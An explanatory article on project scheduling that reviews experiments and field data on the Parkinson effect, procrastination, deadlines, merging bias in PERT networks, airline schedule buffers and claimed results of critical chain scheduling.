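One group of 59 people was paid for accuracy alone in the first and third rounds, and for both accuracy and speed in the second. Another group of 57 had the reverse arrangement. Of two other groups of 41 people each, one was paid for speed throughout and the other received the flat fee throughout.

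Participants in Sydney could also see how long they had been working. The clock updated after each table and whenever they clicked a button, and the clicks recorded who was checking the time. In an earlier word-puzzle experiment by Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald, people were slowest when they earned money only for accuracy, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those participants couldn't monitor the time, so they could hardly have paced their work to match their estimates.

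The table gives averages for the third round, when everyone had some practice.

| Payment | Estimate | Actual time | Each of tables 1–4 | Table 5 | Clock checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 329 s | 343 s | 61 s | 99 s | 5 |
| Accuracy and speed | 318 s | 312 s | 58 s | 80 s | 2 |
| Speed only | 277 s | 286 s | 56 s | 63 s | 0 |
| Flat fee | 373 s | 319 s | 62 s | 70 s | 0 |

The participants who earned money only for accuracy solved the first four tables at about the same pace as the flat-fee group, then spent 99 seconds on the last one. Slow workers would have been slow on every table, so these participants were evidently waiting for the clock to reach their estimate. Waiting was safest on the last table because by then they knew how much time was left.

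About 30 of the 38 extra seconds, or 9% of the whole job, were probably deliberate waiting. The rest were not, because even the speed-only and flat-fee groups took seven or eight seconds longer over the last table than over the others.

Over all three rounds, Lorko and colleagues estimate that people paid only for accuracy gave time estimates 51 seconds higher than people also paid for speed, and took 24 seconds (about 7%) longer to do the work. They therefore used about half of the extra time in their estimates. The two groups had similar estimation errors and similar numbers of incorrect submissions, so the slower group gained nothing in reliability or quality.

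Participants varied a good deal. One expected to need six minutes and allowed himself eight in the rounds where speed didn't pay. Others worked at their own pace throughout, and one asked whether the experimenters had intended the loophole. Nobody could leave the lab until everyone had finished, so finishing early brought no free time. Employees who can go home early have more reason to hurry than the participants did, and those who will only be given another task have less.

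### Tasks that finish exactly on time

Nobody records how fast a task could have been done, so researchers look in project records for indirect signs that people used up the time they were given. One sign is that many tasks end exactly on the planned day, even though few should when durations vary widely.

*Modeling activity times by the Parkinson distribution with a lognormal core* (Trietsch, Mazmanyan and colleagues, 2012) proposed a model for this pattern. The model divides each task's actual duration by its planned duration and assumes that the true ratios are lognormal. A task that takes eight days instead of ten has a ratio of 0.8. Some of these early tasks are recorded with a ratio of exactly 1, because workers use up the remaining time or finish early but report the task as on time. The model also allows for rounding, and the paper found support for it in data from several sources.

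Colin and Vanhoucke (2015), in *Empirical Perspective on Activity Durations for Project-Management Simulation Studies*, tested the model on 24 projects from a database made up mainly of construction work. It fitted 13 of them, and only one of those 13 had ratios that looked lognormal before any correction. In an urban development worth about €1.5 million, 35 of the 71 activities were reported as finishing exactly on schedule, 14 early and 22 late. The true share of early finishes could be anywhere from 20%, if all the on-time reports were accurate, to 69%, if all those activities had actually finished early. The project took 360 working days instead of 291, even though 49 of its activities were reported as on time or early.

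Rounding can produce some of these on-time reports without any slowing or concealment. Among the 13 projects that fitted the model, the median σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the ratio, was 0.64. With that spread and a median ratio of 1, a two-day task has a 31% chance of lasting between 1.5 and 2.5 days, and a foreman who records whole days will then enter it as exactly on time. A ten-day task has a 6% chance of lasting between 9.5 and 10.5 days. Long tasks reported as on time are therefore much better evidence of a Parkinson effect than short ones.

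*A Statistical Method for Estimating Activity Uncertainty Parameters to Improve Project Forecasting* (2019) covers 83 projects with 5,068 activities from an enlarged version of the same database. In one form of its method, an algorithm removes on-time activities from a project until the remaining ratios look lognormal. It removed between 27% and 46% of the activities in an average project, depending on the settings. When the researchers first grouped similar activities, for example by work package, the share removed fell to between 10% and 23%. Some of that drop may be because the groups were small, since a few points are easier to fit than many.

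Another 14 projects dropped out of the analysis because every activity in them was recorded as ending exactly on time. The paper attributes this to the Parkinson effect, but a site manager who copied the planned dates into the record afterwards would produce the same data. The paper also notes that some activities do finish on time. The percentages are therefore rough estimates of how many reports are suspect, and they don't measure how much time was lost, since a concealed early finish may be an hour early or a week early.

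Software developers' records leave similar doubts. Shape of Code's *Parkinson's law, striving to meet a deadline, or happenstance* (2021), a blog post based on more than 200,000 time records, found that developers stopped work exactly on the hour one time in 40 and on the half-hour one time in 48, compared with the one in 60 expected by chance for each. The combined excess is only about one stop in 80, and some of those developers may have been leaving for a meeting. Shape of Code's *Why is actual implementation time often reported in whole hours* (2025) adds that around a third of estimates for short tasks are accurate, though one would expect even these to differ from the actual time by a few minutes.

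### Four reasons why a margin disappears

Teams that appear to use all their time and money may be working more slowly, adding extra polish, reporting falsely or responding to budget rules. Pooling helps with some of these causes much more than with others. Late starts, which the next section covers, can also use up a margin, even if everyone works at full speed.

If people work more slowly because they have time to spare, a smaller allowance limits the waste. A team that needs eight days can waste nearly six of its 13.84 days, but only two if the planner allows ten. But as long as the manager rewards teams for hitting their estimates, this team will still aim for day 10 instead of finishing early. Critical chain scheduling tries to remove this motive by abolishing task due dates. Lorko and colleagues mention it as one possible remedy, but they propose rewarding speed as well as accuracy.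 They cite a study of Californian highway contracts, in which projects with incentives for early completion finished sooner at the same quality, and the benefit to commuters was much larger than the extra payments.

Extra polish is harder to judge, because the time produces something. An engineer with three spare days may test a part again or improve her drawings. If those days are pooled instead, the project uses less time but the client gets a less polished product. If each day of polishing is worth $500 to the client and each day of delay costs $2,000, the manager should take the days back. If the figures are reversed, she should leave the days with the engineer. Lorko's experiment didn't measure this trade-off, because its software ruled out any difference in quality.

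A team may also finish in eight days and report ten. The labour isn't necessarily wasted, since the team may have spent the other two days on another project, but the next team starts two days later than it could have. If the team is a contractor that bills for all ten days, the false report also costs the client money. Lorko and colleagues mention that one of them, while working as a project manager in a large company, noticed that contractors without local competitors usually delivered exactly on the agreed date. Pooling reduces the number of days a team can conceal, but it doesn't give the team a reason to report honestly.

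The rules on unspent money can give teams a further reason to use up their margin, because money, unlike a spare day, is still there if nobody uses it. The five teams each expect to spend $10,000 and hold a margin of $3,840. At the end of the year, each has about $4,000 left on average, slightly more than its margin because an overspent budget counts as zero. If the teams must return what they don't spend, they have reason to buy anything of even slight value to them, and together they could spend an extra $19,900. If the centre also cuts the next budget of any team that underspends, teams may even buy things they would rather not have.

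A team that can carry its savings into the next year has no such reason to spend them, with or without pooling. If nobody can carry savings forward, pooling may only move the problem to the central manager. If the five teams share a reserve of $8,600, about $8,900 of the combined budget is left on average at the end of the year, and a central manager who must return that money has the same reason to spend it. That is less than half of what would be left with separate reserves, but only because the pooled reserve is smaller than the separate ones combined.

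Budget holders also pad their requests. Lorko and colleagues review research on budgetary slack, the deliberate overestimation of what a task will cost. They report that planners often create slack when they know more about the costs than their superiors do. This slack raises consumption only if the budget holders spend it.

### How large the effect is

If the five teams in the running example used up all their padding whenever they finished early, their project would take about 70 days on average instead of 50. The experiments suggest a smaller effect. Aronson's students took three of their ten extra minutes when they were free to choose, and the participants in Sydney used about half of the time they had added to their estimates. These shares of the project's 19.2 days of padding would lengthen it by about six to nine days. The 7% difference in working time in Sydney would add 3.5 days.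 All of these figures come from tasks that took minutes, so they are unlikely to carry over exactly to tasks that take weeks.

The effect doesn't always occur. In the third round in Sydney, the flat-fee group estimated 373 seconds and finished in 319. Its members gained nothing by matching their estimate, so they stopped when they were done. Spare time also goes unused when the person who pads the estimate doesn't control the pace. Users of shared computers often overstate how long their jobs will run, but an ordinary program stops when it has finished, even if its user requested a longer slot (language models with a token budget are a separate case). A task that needs its whole allowance has no spare time to fill, which was probably true of the 22 activities in the urban development that finished late.

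Even a 7% effect would matter for the comparison between pooling and the soft budget constraint. With no Parkinson effect, pooling saved the five teams only $1,060, or about 2% of their expected spending. If local margins lead the teams to spend 7% more than they need, they waste another $3,500. If pooling prevents all of that waste, it still saves money as long as the prospect of a rescue raises spending by less than about 9%. If it prevents only half, because the teams still polish their work or aim at their estimates, the limit is just under 6%.

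## Do people start late when a deadline leaves slack?

A team can also use up its margin by starting late, even if it works no more slowly. Goldratt called this the student syndrome. Someone reading project records often can't tell it from the Parkinson effect, because a task started four days late and a task stretched by four days can both end on the planned date. But the two habits leave a project in very different positions when something goes wrong.

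### A setback after a late start

Suppose a task needs 10 working days and is due at the end of day 14. One worker starts on day 1 at full speed. Another starts on day 1 but paces himself to fill all 14 days. A third starts on day 5, the latest day she could start and still finish on time, and works at full speed. Halfway through the work, each discovers a problem that adds three days, and the second worker then speeds up.

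| | Prompt start | Slow work | Late start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish if nothing goes wrong | Day 10 | Day 14 | Day 14 |
| Problem appears | End of day 5 | End of day 7 | End of day 9 |
| Spare days left at that point | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Finish after the setback | Day 13 | Day 15 | Day 17 |
| Days of labour | 13 | 15 | 13 |

The late starter has used all her spare days before she knows she needs any. She also learns of the problem four days later than the prompt worker, which leaves her less time to find help or warn the client. The slow worker still has two spare days, though he would also be three days late if the problem appeared only at the end.

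Slow work uses more labour than a late start, so it matters more to a manager who pays by the day, but a late start puts the deadline at greater risk. In the five-task example, a team with 13.84 days has a 90% chance of finishing on time if it starts at once, and a 50% chance if it waits out its 3.84-day margin before starting.

### Present bias

*Trajectories of procrastination among Swedish University students over one academic year* defines procrastination as putting off something one intended to do despite expecting to be worse off for it. Economists usually explain it by present bias, the tendency to give today's costs and benefits extra weight compared with all later ones.

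Suppose the worker in the example finds starting the hardest part. Starting on day 1 takes effort that she values at $100, and each day of delay adds $10 because she forgets more of the briefing. She must start by day 5. She counts today's effort in full but effort on any later day at 80%.

| Day | Cost of starting today | How starting tomorrow feels | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 0.8 × $110 = $88 | Wait |
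| 2 | $110 | 0.8 × $120 = $96 | Wait |
| 3 | $120 | 0.8 × $130 = $104 | Wait |
| 4 | $130 | 0.8 × $140 = $112 | Wait |
| 5 | $140 | – | Start |

Every day the worker sincerely plans to start tomorrow, and she ends up paying $140 for something that would have cost $100. If she gave all days equal weight, she would start on day 1.

People who know they tend to put off starting do better. On day 2, such a worker foresees that if she waits, she will keep waiting until day 5. Starting then would cost $140, which feels like 0.8 × $140 = $112 on day 2. Starting now costs $110, so she starts. She would do better still by committing in advance to start on day 1. The evening before, every possible start is in the future and gets the same 80% weight, so she prefers day 1 and may welcome a deadline that holds her to it.

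A constant weight of 80% is a simplification. *Procrastination with variable present bias* (2016) lets this weight vary, on the grounds that even the laziest student eventually makes an effort to avoid later penalties. In the example, the worker starts on day 1 if she happens to give tomorrow a weight above 91%.

Studies of individuals link procrastination to how steeply people discount the future, but they differ on whether the discounting of rewards matters. Zhang and Ma (2024), in *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, tracked people's progress through a long task and found that those who discounted future rewards more steeply procrastinated more. *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior* found no significant link with the discounting of rewards, but people who discounted future effort steeply chose "tomorrow" more often in the laboratory and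 took longer to return administrative forms from home. The statistical model in the second study explained less than a quarter of the differences in delay, so much of why some people start later than others remains unknown.

### Good reasons to wait

An engineer with a more urgent job should do that job first. *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (2025) describes how starting now postpones other useful work, while waiting barely lowers the chance of finishing on time when the deadline is far away. Hyndman and Bisin (2021), in *Procrastination, Self-Imposed Deadlines and Other Commitment Devices*, model someone for whom the burden of working varies randomly from day to day, and show that the best plan is to wait until that burden falls below a threshold.

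Waiting also makes sense if the requirements may change. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the client revises the specification at the end of day 4 and makes all the work so far worthless. If a day of work costs $500, starting on day 1 wastes an expected 0.3 × 4 × $500 = $600. Suppose there is also a 20% chance of the three-day setback. An early start prevents the resulting delay unless the client has changed the specification, so it saves an average of 0.7 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.42 days of lateness. The worker should wait if a day of lateness costs less than about $1,430 and start at once if it costs more.

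Lateness may matter less to a worker than to the project. An engineer working on three projects may have good reason to leave one until last, but that project still loses its safety margin. To prevent this, a manager has to change the engineer's priorities, because better self-control would make no difference.

A late start doesn't prove that someone has procrastinated. Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, point out that patient and present-biased people both wait for a moment when the task is easy enough, but present-biased people insist on an easier one. Completion dates alone therefore give a manager poor evidence of whether someone is patient or present-biased.

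### When people actually do the work

Records of students' study hours show less delay than students' descriptions of themselves suggest. *Trajectories of procrastination* reports that about half of university students call themselves procrastinators. In *Field and Online Experiments on Procrastination and Willpower*, Burger, Charness and Lynham (2010) offered 74 students in California $95 for studying 75 hours in a library room within five weeks. The 22 students who had no weekly targets and completed the 75 hours averaged 13.9, 16.1, 13.8, 16.3 and 15.3 hours in successive weeks. They did 42% of their hours in the last two weeks, compared with 40% at a perfectly even pace.

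Individual students differed widely from the average. Among all 37 students who finished, with or without targets, 11 did at least half of their hours in the last two weeks and 4 did at least half in the first two. The figures leave out the other 37 students, most of whom logged no hours after the second week. 75 hours is too much to leave until the last few days, so this task gave students less room to delay than an essay would have.

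Burger and colleagues also asked 69 other students how they would spread the same 75 hours. Those who described their ideal plan spread the hours roughly evenly. Those who predicted what they would actually do expected to work 13.6 hours in the first week and 18.9 in the last. The students evidently expected to put off work they would rather spread evenly, as present bias predicts.

The best workplace evidence comes from US patent examiners, who have to meet a quota every two weeks and finish many of their first reviews on the last day. The US Commerce Department suspected procrastination, but Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Procrastination at the Patent Office?*, warned that a last-minute rush doesn't prove it, so they also looked for signs of haste. An examiner who is short of time can reject an application on weak grounds and examine it properly in a later round, whereas an approval is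 final. Examiners approved far fewer of the applications they first reviewed on the last day, and later corrected many poor rejections. Some may have saved the difficult cases for last, but examiners can't have been waiting for work, because the office has a large backlog.

Delay seems to harm students' results only modestly. *Cross-Subject Predictive Validity for Learning Outcomes of Delayed Start Behavior* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which procrastination correlated at −0.24 with course grades and −0.11 with assessment scores. Grades often include marks for handing work in, which may explain the difference.

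### Do intermediate deadlines help?

If people start late because the deadline is far away, a manager could set earlier deadlines for parts of the work. Ariely and Wertenbroch tested this in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002) on 99 professionals taking a course at MIT, who had to write three short papers. One section of the course had evenly spaced deadlines. Students in the other section chose their own deadlines at the start and lost 1% of a paper's grade for each day it was late.

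Ariely and Wertenbroch compared a section of students who set their own deadlines for three papers with a section whose deadlines were imposed. Only 27% of the students who set their own deadlines chose the last day of the course for all three papers, although this would have given them the most freedom. The average deadlines in their section were 42, 26 and 10 days before the end of the course. Their papers earned an average grade of 85.7, compared with 88.8 in the section with imposed deadlines. However, Ariely and Wertenbroch assigned whole sections rather than individual students, so other differences between the sections could have affected the grades.

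Their second study assigned 60 proofreaders individually to weekly deadlines, deadlines they set themselves, or a single deadline at the end. Each had three weeks to find planted errors in three dull texts. They earned 10 cents for each error they found and lost $1 for each day they were late. Proofreaders with weekly deadlines found the most errors and had the shortest delays. Those who set their own deadlines came next, and those with a single deadline did worst. This experiment became the standard evidence that imposed intermediate deadlines work.

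Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, repeated the proofreading study with 124 people and found no significant differences between the three groups in errors found, days late or earnings. A nearly identical run with 120 people the year before had given the same result. The replication appeared in *Psychological Science* (2026), which had also published the original. It differed from the original because the old instructions no longer existed, participants worked online, and both pay and penalties were doubled. Many participants failed to submit their texts, whereas the original study reported no dropouts. But the sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting effects as big as the original ones.

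Two other experiments used harsher penalties. In Burger and colleagues' library study, some students had to study for at least 12 hours by the end of the first week, 24 by the end of the second and so on, or lose the whole $95. Of these students, 39.5% finished, compared with 61.1% of those without targets. Among the students without targets, 38.9% would have met the weekly targets anyway. The targets apparently didn't make anyone study earlier, and they excluded students who would have caught up.

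Bisin and Hyndman gave 197 students two weeks to put three lists of words in alphabetical order, for $15 a list. Students with intermediate deadlines often began shortly before each one, made a mistake and ran out of time to correct it. Students with only the final deadline could try again later.

| Experiment | Participants | Cost of missing an intermediate date | Result with imposed dates | Result without |
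|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and Wertenbroch, proofreading | 60 | $1 a day | Most errors found | Fewest errors found |
| Hyndman and Bisin, proofreading | 124 | $2 a day | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Burger and colleagues, library hours | 74 | The whole $95 | 39.5% finished | 61.1% finished |
| Bisin and Hyndman, word lists | 197 | $15 for that list | 40.6% of lists completed | 47.0% of lists completed |

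The evidence that strict deadlines do harm is also fairly weak. The difference in the library study could be chance (p = 0.062). In the word-list study, only the group that set its own deadlines did significantly worse than the group with no deadlines, completing 36.8% of its lists. Intermediate deadlines do lead people to finish some work earlier, as Hyndman and Bisin acknowledge, but they don't reliably produce more or better work. The participants were students doing optional tasks for small sums, and they could drop out more easily than employees can.

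### Does removing the slack bring the start forward?

Critical chain scheduling cuts the time allowed for a task to roughly what it needs and removes the task's due date. The deadline experiments added due dates without changing the total time available, so they can't show the effect of a shorter time allowance by itself.

Removing spare days and dropping the due date may work against each other, as the present-biased worker shows. Suppose her manager takes away the four spare days but keeps a due date at the end of day 10, and each day of lateness costs her $30. Waiting until day 2 now feels like a cost of 0.8 × ($110 + $30) = $112, which is more than the $100 cost of starting immediately, so she starts at once. If the manager also drops the due date and promises not to blame her for an overrun, waiting feels like $88 again, and with no last possible start date, she could keep postponing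 indefinitely.

The manager then needs to make waiting unpleasant today. In the example, an immediate cost of more than $12 is enough. Goldratt's daily reports might make waiting unpleasant enough, since a worker who reports ten days remaining on both Monday and Tuesday has to explain why the number hasn't dropped.

A reform at the US Patent Office suggests that steady pressure of this kind can work. In 2011 the office kept its two-week quotas but added bonuses based on how many days examiners took to complete their reviews. *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2024) found that the share of first reviews completed on the last day promptly fell by about half. The signs of hasty rejections almost disappeared, and examiners' decisions were no less accurate when compared with those of the European Patent Office. Frakes and Wasserman infer that deadlines may encourage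 people to delay, which supports Goldratt's case for abolishing them. But the examiners earned money and promotion by being quick, and a daily report without a reward may have less effect.

An experimenter could separate the two parts of Goldratt's remedy by giving some teams 10 days and others 14, then setting a due date for half the teams in each group and asking the other half only for daily reports. Until someone runs this experiment, a manager who adopts critical chain should record when each task starts and ends. If each of the five teams starts two days after its work arrives, the project loses ten days, which is more than its reserve of 8.6, and the chance of finishing within the planned 58.6 days falls from 90% to 42%.

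## Why late tasks delay a project and early ones rarely help

Even if every team works at full speed, finishing a task early saves the project no time when the next team can't start before its planned date, but delays still carry over in full.

### The cost of fixed start dates

Suppose each of the five tasks is planned to take 10 days, the next team never starts before those 10 days are up, and any delay pushes back all the later dates. Each task then adds 10 days or its actual duration to the project, whichever is longer. Half the tasks run late, by 2.4 days on average. The other half finish early by the same average amount, but the next team still waits until day 10. A task therefore adds 11.2 days on average, and all five take 56 days instead of the planned 50.

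Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, gave the general calculation for two normally distributed quantities. If *A* and *B* have means μ₁ and μ₂, the average of the larger one is

μ₁ × Φ(α) + μ₂ × Φ(−α) + *s* × φ(α), with α = (μ₁ − μ₂) / *s*.

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between *A* and *B*, Φ(α) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below α, and φ(α) is the height of its bell curve at α. A planned duration has no spread, so *s* is the task's own standard deviation of 3 days. With a plan of 10 days, α is 0 and the average is 5 + 5 + 3 × 0.399 = 11.2 days. With the padded plan of 13.84 days, α is −1.28 and the average is 10 × 0.1 + 13.84 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.176 = 13.99 days, or 69.9 days for five tasks.

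A less wasteful rule keeps the original calendar dates after a delay. If the first task ends on day 12 and the second takes only eight days, the third can still start on day 20 as planned. An early finish then helps when the project is already behind. The table gives the average duration under each rule, assuming that when dates are fixed, the client also doesn't take delivery early.

| | 10 days planned per task | 13.84 days planned per task |
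|---|---|---|
| Teams hand on work at once | 50.0 days | 50.0 days |
| Calendar dates stay fixed | 53.9 days | 69.4 days |
| Each delay moves later dates back | 56.0 days | 69.9 days |

Under the last rule, the padded project takes about 20 days longer than necessary. Trimming the estimates recovers 14 of those days, even if nobody starts early. The manager needs earlier handovers only to recover the other six.

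Fixed dates also make the pooled reserve less effective. With 8.6 spare days at the end, the project has a 90% chance of finishing within 58.6 days if teams hand on work as soon as they finish it. The chance falls to about 87% if the calendar dates stay fixed, and to 76% if each delay moves the later dates back.

### Why the next team doesn't start early

When a task finishes early, the next team may be working on another job, or its materials may not have arrived. Exepron, a software vendor, points out that crews, deliveries and approvals don't usually move forward just because the previous task went well. The remedy is advance warning, such as the daily reports in Goldratt's novel of how many days of work remain. A warning saves at most 1.2 days per handover when the plan allows 10 days. If each day of delay costs the project $2,000, the manager can justify spending up to about $2,400 per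 handover on readiness. That isn't enough to keep an expensive crew idle for a week. A contractor with other clients may need a fee to agree to a range of start dates.

Sometimes the next team is free but doesn't know the work is ready because, as Goldratt described, the worker keeps quiet about finishing early. A bonus for early completion gives him a reason to report it. The manager can also let the next team inspect the work in progress, so it doesn't have to rely on the worker's report.

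A bonus may not be enough if the worker fears being given less time for the next task. The manager then has to either promise not to cut the worker's allowance or base estimates on the records of many similar tasks. If an estimate is the average of 20 past tasks, finishing one of them three days early shortens the next estimate by about an hour, assuming eight-hour days.

Pooling the reserve doesn't provide any of these remedies, so a manager who pools it without changing the teams' bookings and incentives will still lose the benefit of most early finishes.

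### Spare minutes between flights

Airlines can't easily use early arrivals, because the passengers for the next flight have tickets for a fixed time. An aircraft leaves at its scheduled time or when it is ready, whichever is later. *Gauging the Effectiveness of Airline Schedule Buffers in Reducing Arrival Delays* (Brueckner, Czerny and Gaggero, 2024) starts from this rule and follows individual aircraft through about 4.2 million US domestic flights in 2018.

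Brueckner and colleagues measured the spare time in airline schedules against the shortest time recorded for the same type of aircraft on the same route or at the same airport. The average schedule had 30.7 spare minutes for the flight and 37.6 for the stop before it. Much of this time covers ordinary taxiing, queues and headwinds, so the true safety margins are smaller.

Flights arrived 2.8 minutes late on average, or 11.2 minutes if early arrivals count as on time. Early flights offset three quarters of the lateness in the simple average, but they do little for passengers on the late ones.

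Each minute an aircraft arrived late added 0.27 minutes to its next flight's delay. An extra spare minute on the ground reduced that delay by 0.18 minutes, and an extra minute in the flight schedule reduced it by 0.57. A spare ground minute helps only if the aircraft would otherwise have left late, whereas an extra scheduled flight minute counts on every flight and should, in theory, cut the measured delay by a full minute. The actual reduction may be smaller because crews fly more slowly when the schedule is generous, but the study doesn't test this.

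Airlines give more spare time to flights that tend to run late, which makes spare time look less useful than it is. Brueckner and colleagues corrected for this by using each airline's average spare time at similar airports and on similar routes. Without the correction, the estimated benefits are about half as large.

If early arrivals count as on time, each spare minute reduces delay by 0.17 minutes on the ground and 0.24 minutes in flight. Local margins therefore limit the spread of delays, but each minute held prevents much less than a minute of delay. We can't tell from the study whether these margins are worth the cost of idle aircraft and occupied gates. But an airline can't replace them all with one reserve at the end of the day, because it promises passengers on each flight a specific arrival time.

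### When several tasks must finish together

Early finishes can also be useless even when everyone is ready to start the next step. If five teams work in parallel and the next step needs all five results, it can't start until the slowest team finishes, however early the other four are done.

*Do projects really end late?* uses dice to teach the problem. One die averages 3.5, but the higher of two dice averages 4.47. A planner who adds up average durations along the longest path through a project makes the same mistake as someone who expects the higher of two dice to average 3.5. Schedulers call this mistake "merging bias".

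Suppose two independent tasks start together, and their durations are normally distributed with a mean of 10 days and a standard deviation of 3 days. The difference between their durations has a standard deviation of √(9 + 9) = 4.24 days, so Clark's formula gives an average of 10 + 4.24 × 0.399 = 11.7 days until both finish. For *n* such tasks, the chance that all finish by a given day is the chance for one task raised to the power *n*. With five tasks, the average time until all finish is 1.163 standard deviations above the mean for one task, or 10 + 1.163 × 3 = 13.5 days.

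| Tasks side by side | Average wait for the last | Chance that all finish by day 10 | Date with a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 days | 50% | Day 13.8 |
| 2 | 11.7 days | 25% | Day 14.9 |
| 3 | 12.5 days | 12.5% | Day 15.5 |
| 5 | 13.5 days | 3% | Day 16.1 |
| 10 | 14.6 days | 0.1% | Day 16.9 |

Large projects have much bigger merges. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* describes a US Coast Guard ship whose delivery milestone had 57 predecessors and was already five days behind. If each predecessor independently had a 95% chance of being on time, the chance of all 57 being on time would be 5%. The programme office and the shipbuilder had not run a schedule risk analysis, because the contract didn't require one.

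### An error that planners have known about since the 1960s

The US Navy developed PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, to plan its Polaris missile. PERT treats task durations as uncertain, but its users usually replaced each duration with its average and then looked for the longest path. In 1962 the mathematician D. Ray Fulkerson, then at the RAND Corporation, showed that this generally gives an expected finish date that is too early (Möhring, 2012, *D. Ray Fulkerson and Project Scheduling*).

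A project can't finish before the path with the longest average duration does, and it finishes later whenever another path takes longer. The project's average duration is therefore at least as long as that path's average, and the two are equal only if that path is always the longest.

Fulkerson proposed working through the project from start to finish and calculating the expected maximum at each point where paths merge. The resulting estimate is generally still too low, but it is more accurate than PERT's. MacCrimmon and Ryavec (1964), in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions*, examined the size and direction of PERT's errors for both single tasks and whole networks. Two years later, *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* described a real project whose manager would have thought his chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor.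 The bias is worst when many parallel paths have similar average durations and large variances.

The exact calculation is still impractical for large networks, so planners use simulation. Fulkerson thought PERT useful but complained of "much hard-sell advertising and exaggerated claims."

Correlation between tasks reduces merging bias, although it increases the reserve that a sequence of tasks needs. With a correlation of 0.3 between every pair, the average wait for five parallel tasks falls from 13.5 days to 12.9. If all five always take equally long, the average wait is 10 days, because the slowest is no slower than the rest. *Origins of schedule overrun* (Grey, 2010) likewise notes that strongly correlated tasks act as a single source of uncertainty. A planner therefore has to know whether tasks run in sequence or in parallel to tell whether shared causes of delay hurt or help the schedule.

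### How much merging explains on building sites

Ballesteros-Pérez, Sanz-Ablanedo and colleagues (2020), in *Duration and cost variability of construction activities*, compared planned and actual durations for 5,289 activities in 101 projects. They found a typical ratio of actual to planned time of 1.02, with a very wide spread, and concluded that construction activities do not end late on average. The projects still took an average of 240 days instead of the planned 221. They attribute the overrun to the spread in durations, which causes delays wherever paths merge, and estimate that a typical construction schedule has at least three paths.

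The conclusion about averages is too strong, because the ratio of 1.02 comes from averaging logarithms. Suppose two jobs are each planned for ten days, and one takes 20 days while the other takes five. Their logarithmic errors cancel, but the two jobs take 25 days in total instead of 20. If the ratios were lognormal with the reported spread, the ordinary average would be about 1.13. The study also leaves out 279 unplanned activities, and extra work can make a project late without any merging.

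Ballesteros-Pérez and colleagues also examined 746 road contracts in Florida, which typically took about 60% longer than planned. They argue that merging explains this, because the longest of three or four paths should exceed the average by about one standard deviation, and the overrun is close to one standard deviation of a single activity. But a path contains many activities, whose delays partly cancel. If a path has ten independent activities of similar length, its relative spread is about a third of a single activity's, and merging adds roughly 15%. Most of the overrun in Florida therefore probably has other causes.

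Optimistic estimates are one possible reason projects finish late. Trietsch and Baker (2011), in *PERT 21*, analysed nine projects and found that eight would have missed completion dates meant to give them a 90% chance of finishing on time. Those dates assumed independent tasks and unbiased estimates, and bias in the estimates was the main cause of the misses.

Delays can also cause further delays. In simulations, Grey found that merging alone didn't produce the long tail of very late finishes that experienced planners expect. He then assumed that tasks take longer when they start late, because crews work out of sequence, move between sites and redo work. When a late start could add up to 50% to a task's duration, very late finishes became much more common. His model doesn't represent a real project, but it shows how late tasks could do more harm than just pushing back the start of later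 ones.

### What a reserve of days can't remove

Merging bias remains even if nobody pads an estimate and every team passes on its work immediately. Suppose each of the five steps in the running example consists of two parallel tasks that must both finish before the next step starts. The project then takes 5 × 11.7 = 58.5 days on average instead of 50. A planner who looks at only one task in each step would hold a reserve of 8.6 days and promise to finish by day 58.6. That is almost the same as the average duration, and the chance of finishing on time would be barely better than even. A 90% chance requires a reserve of 15.6 days.

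A pooled reserve can cover merging bias if the planner simulates the whole network and makes the reserve large enough, but it doesn't make the expected finish earlier. Starting some of the work sooner can, and a feeding buffer is meant to do this. If one of two parallel tasks starts 3.84 days before the other, the expected time from the second task's start until both are done falls from 11.7 days to 10.4.

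Sharing people can help more than sharing days. If the five parallel teams could do each other's work without losing time, those that finished early would help the others until all five tasks were done. The work would still average 50 team-days, so the next step could start on day 10 on average instead of day 13.5. Few real teams are this interchangeable, but even one engineer who can move to the slowest task lets the project use time that the other teams have saved.

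## What happened where margins were pooled

Companies that adopt critical chain scheduling usually change how their people divide their time when they pool their spare days. Many report large gains, but it is hard to tell how much comes from the pooled reserve.

### What adopters report

Leach claimed that critical chain projects normally finish in less than half the time that projects took under earlier methods, but his own example shows a smaller saving from pooling. It has four tasks, each with an even chance of finishing within one unit of time and a 90% chance of finishing within two. The plan is eight units long if each task is padded and six if the margin is pooled, a quarter shorter. If padded projects use all eight units, pooling can't halve their duration unless people also work differently, because finishing in four leaves no margin at all.

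Most of the figures in circulation come from firms that sell the method and from their customers. The first four rows of the table come from a list of results from customers of Realization Technologies, a supplier of critical chain software. *Using Games and Simulations to Overcome Two Obstacles that Block the Introduction* (Huang, 2011), a doctoral thesis from Taiwan, reprints that list. The last row is a claim about the electronics firm Harris that *Comparing Critical Chain Project Management with Critical Path Method* (Montazeri, 2017) repeats from an earlier article.

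| Adopter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ABB Halle, transformer repair | 42 projects in 2007, 68% on time | 54 projects in 2008, 83% on time |
| ABB Córdoba, engineering of transformers | 8 months | 3 months |
| Action Park, theme parks | 121 projects in 2004 | 142 in 2005, 153 in 2006 |
| Airgo Networks, first silicon to production | 19 months for the first generation | 8 months for the second |
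| Harris, new wafer factory | 28 to 36 months (industry norm) | Under 14 months |

Some of these comparisons are weak. Engineers usually develop the second generation of a product faster than the first, whatever schedule they use. Harris compared its factory with an industry norm, not with a factory it had built before.

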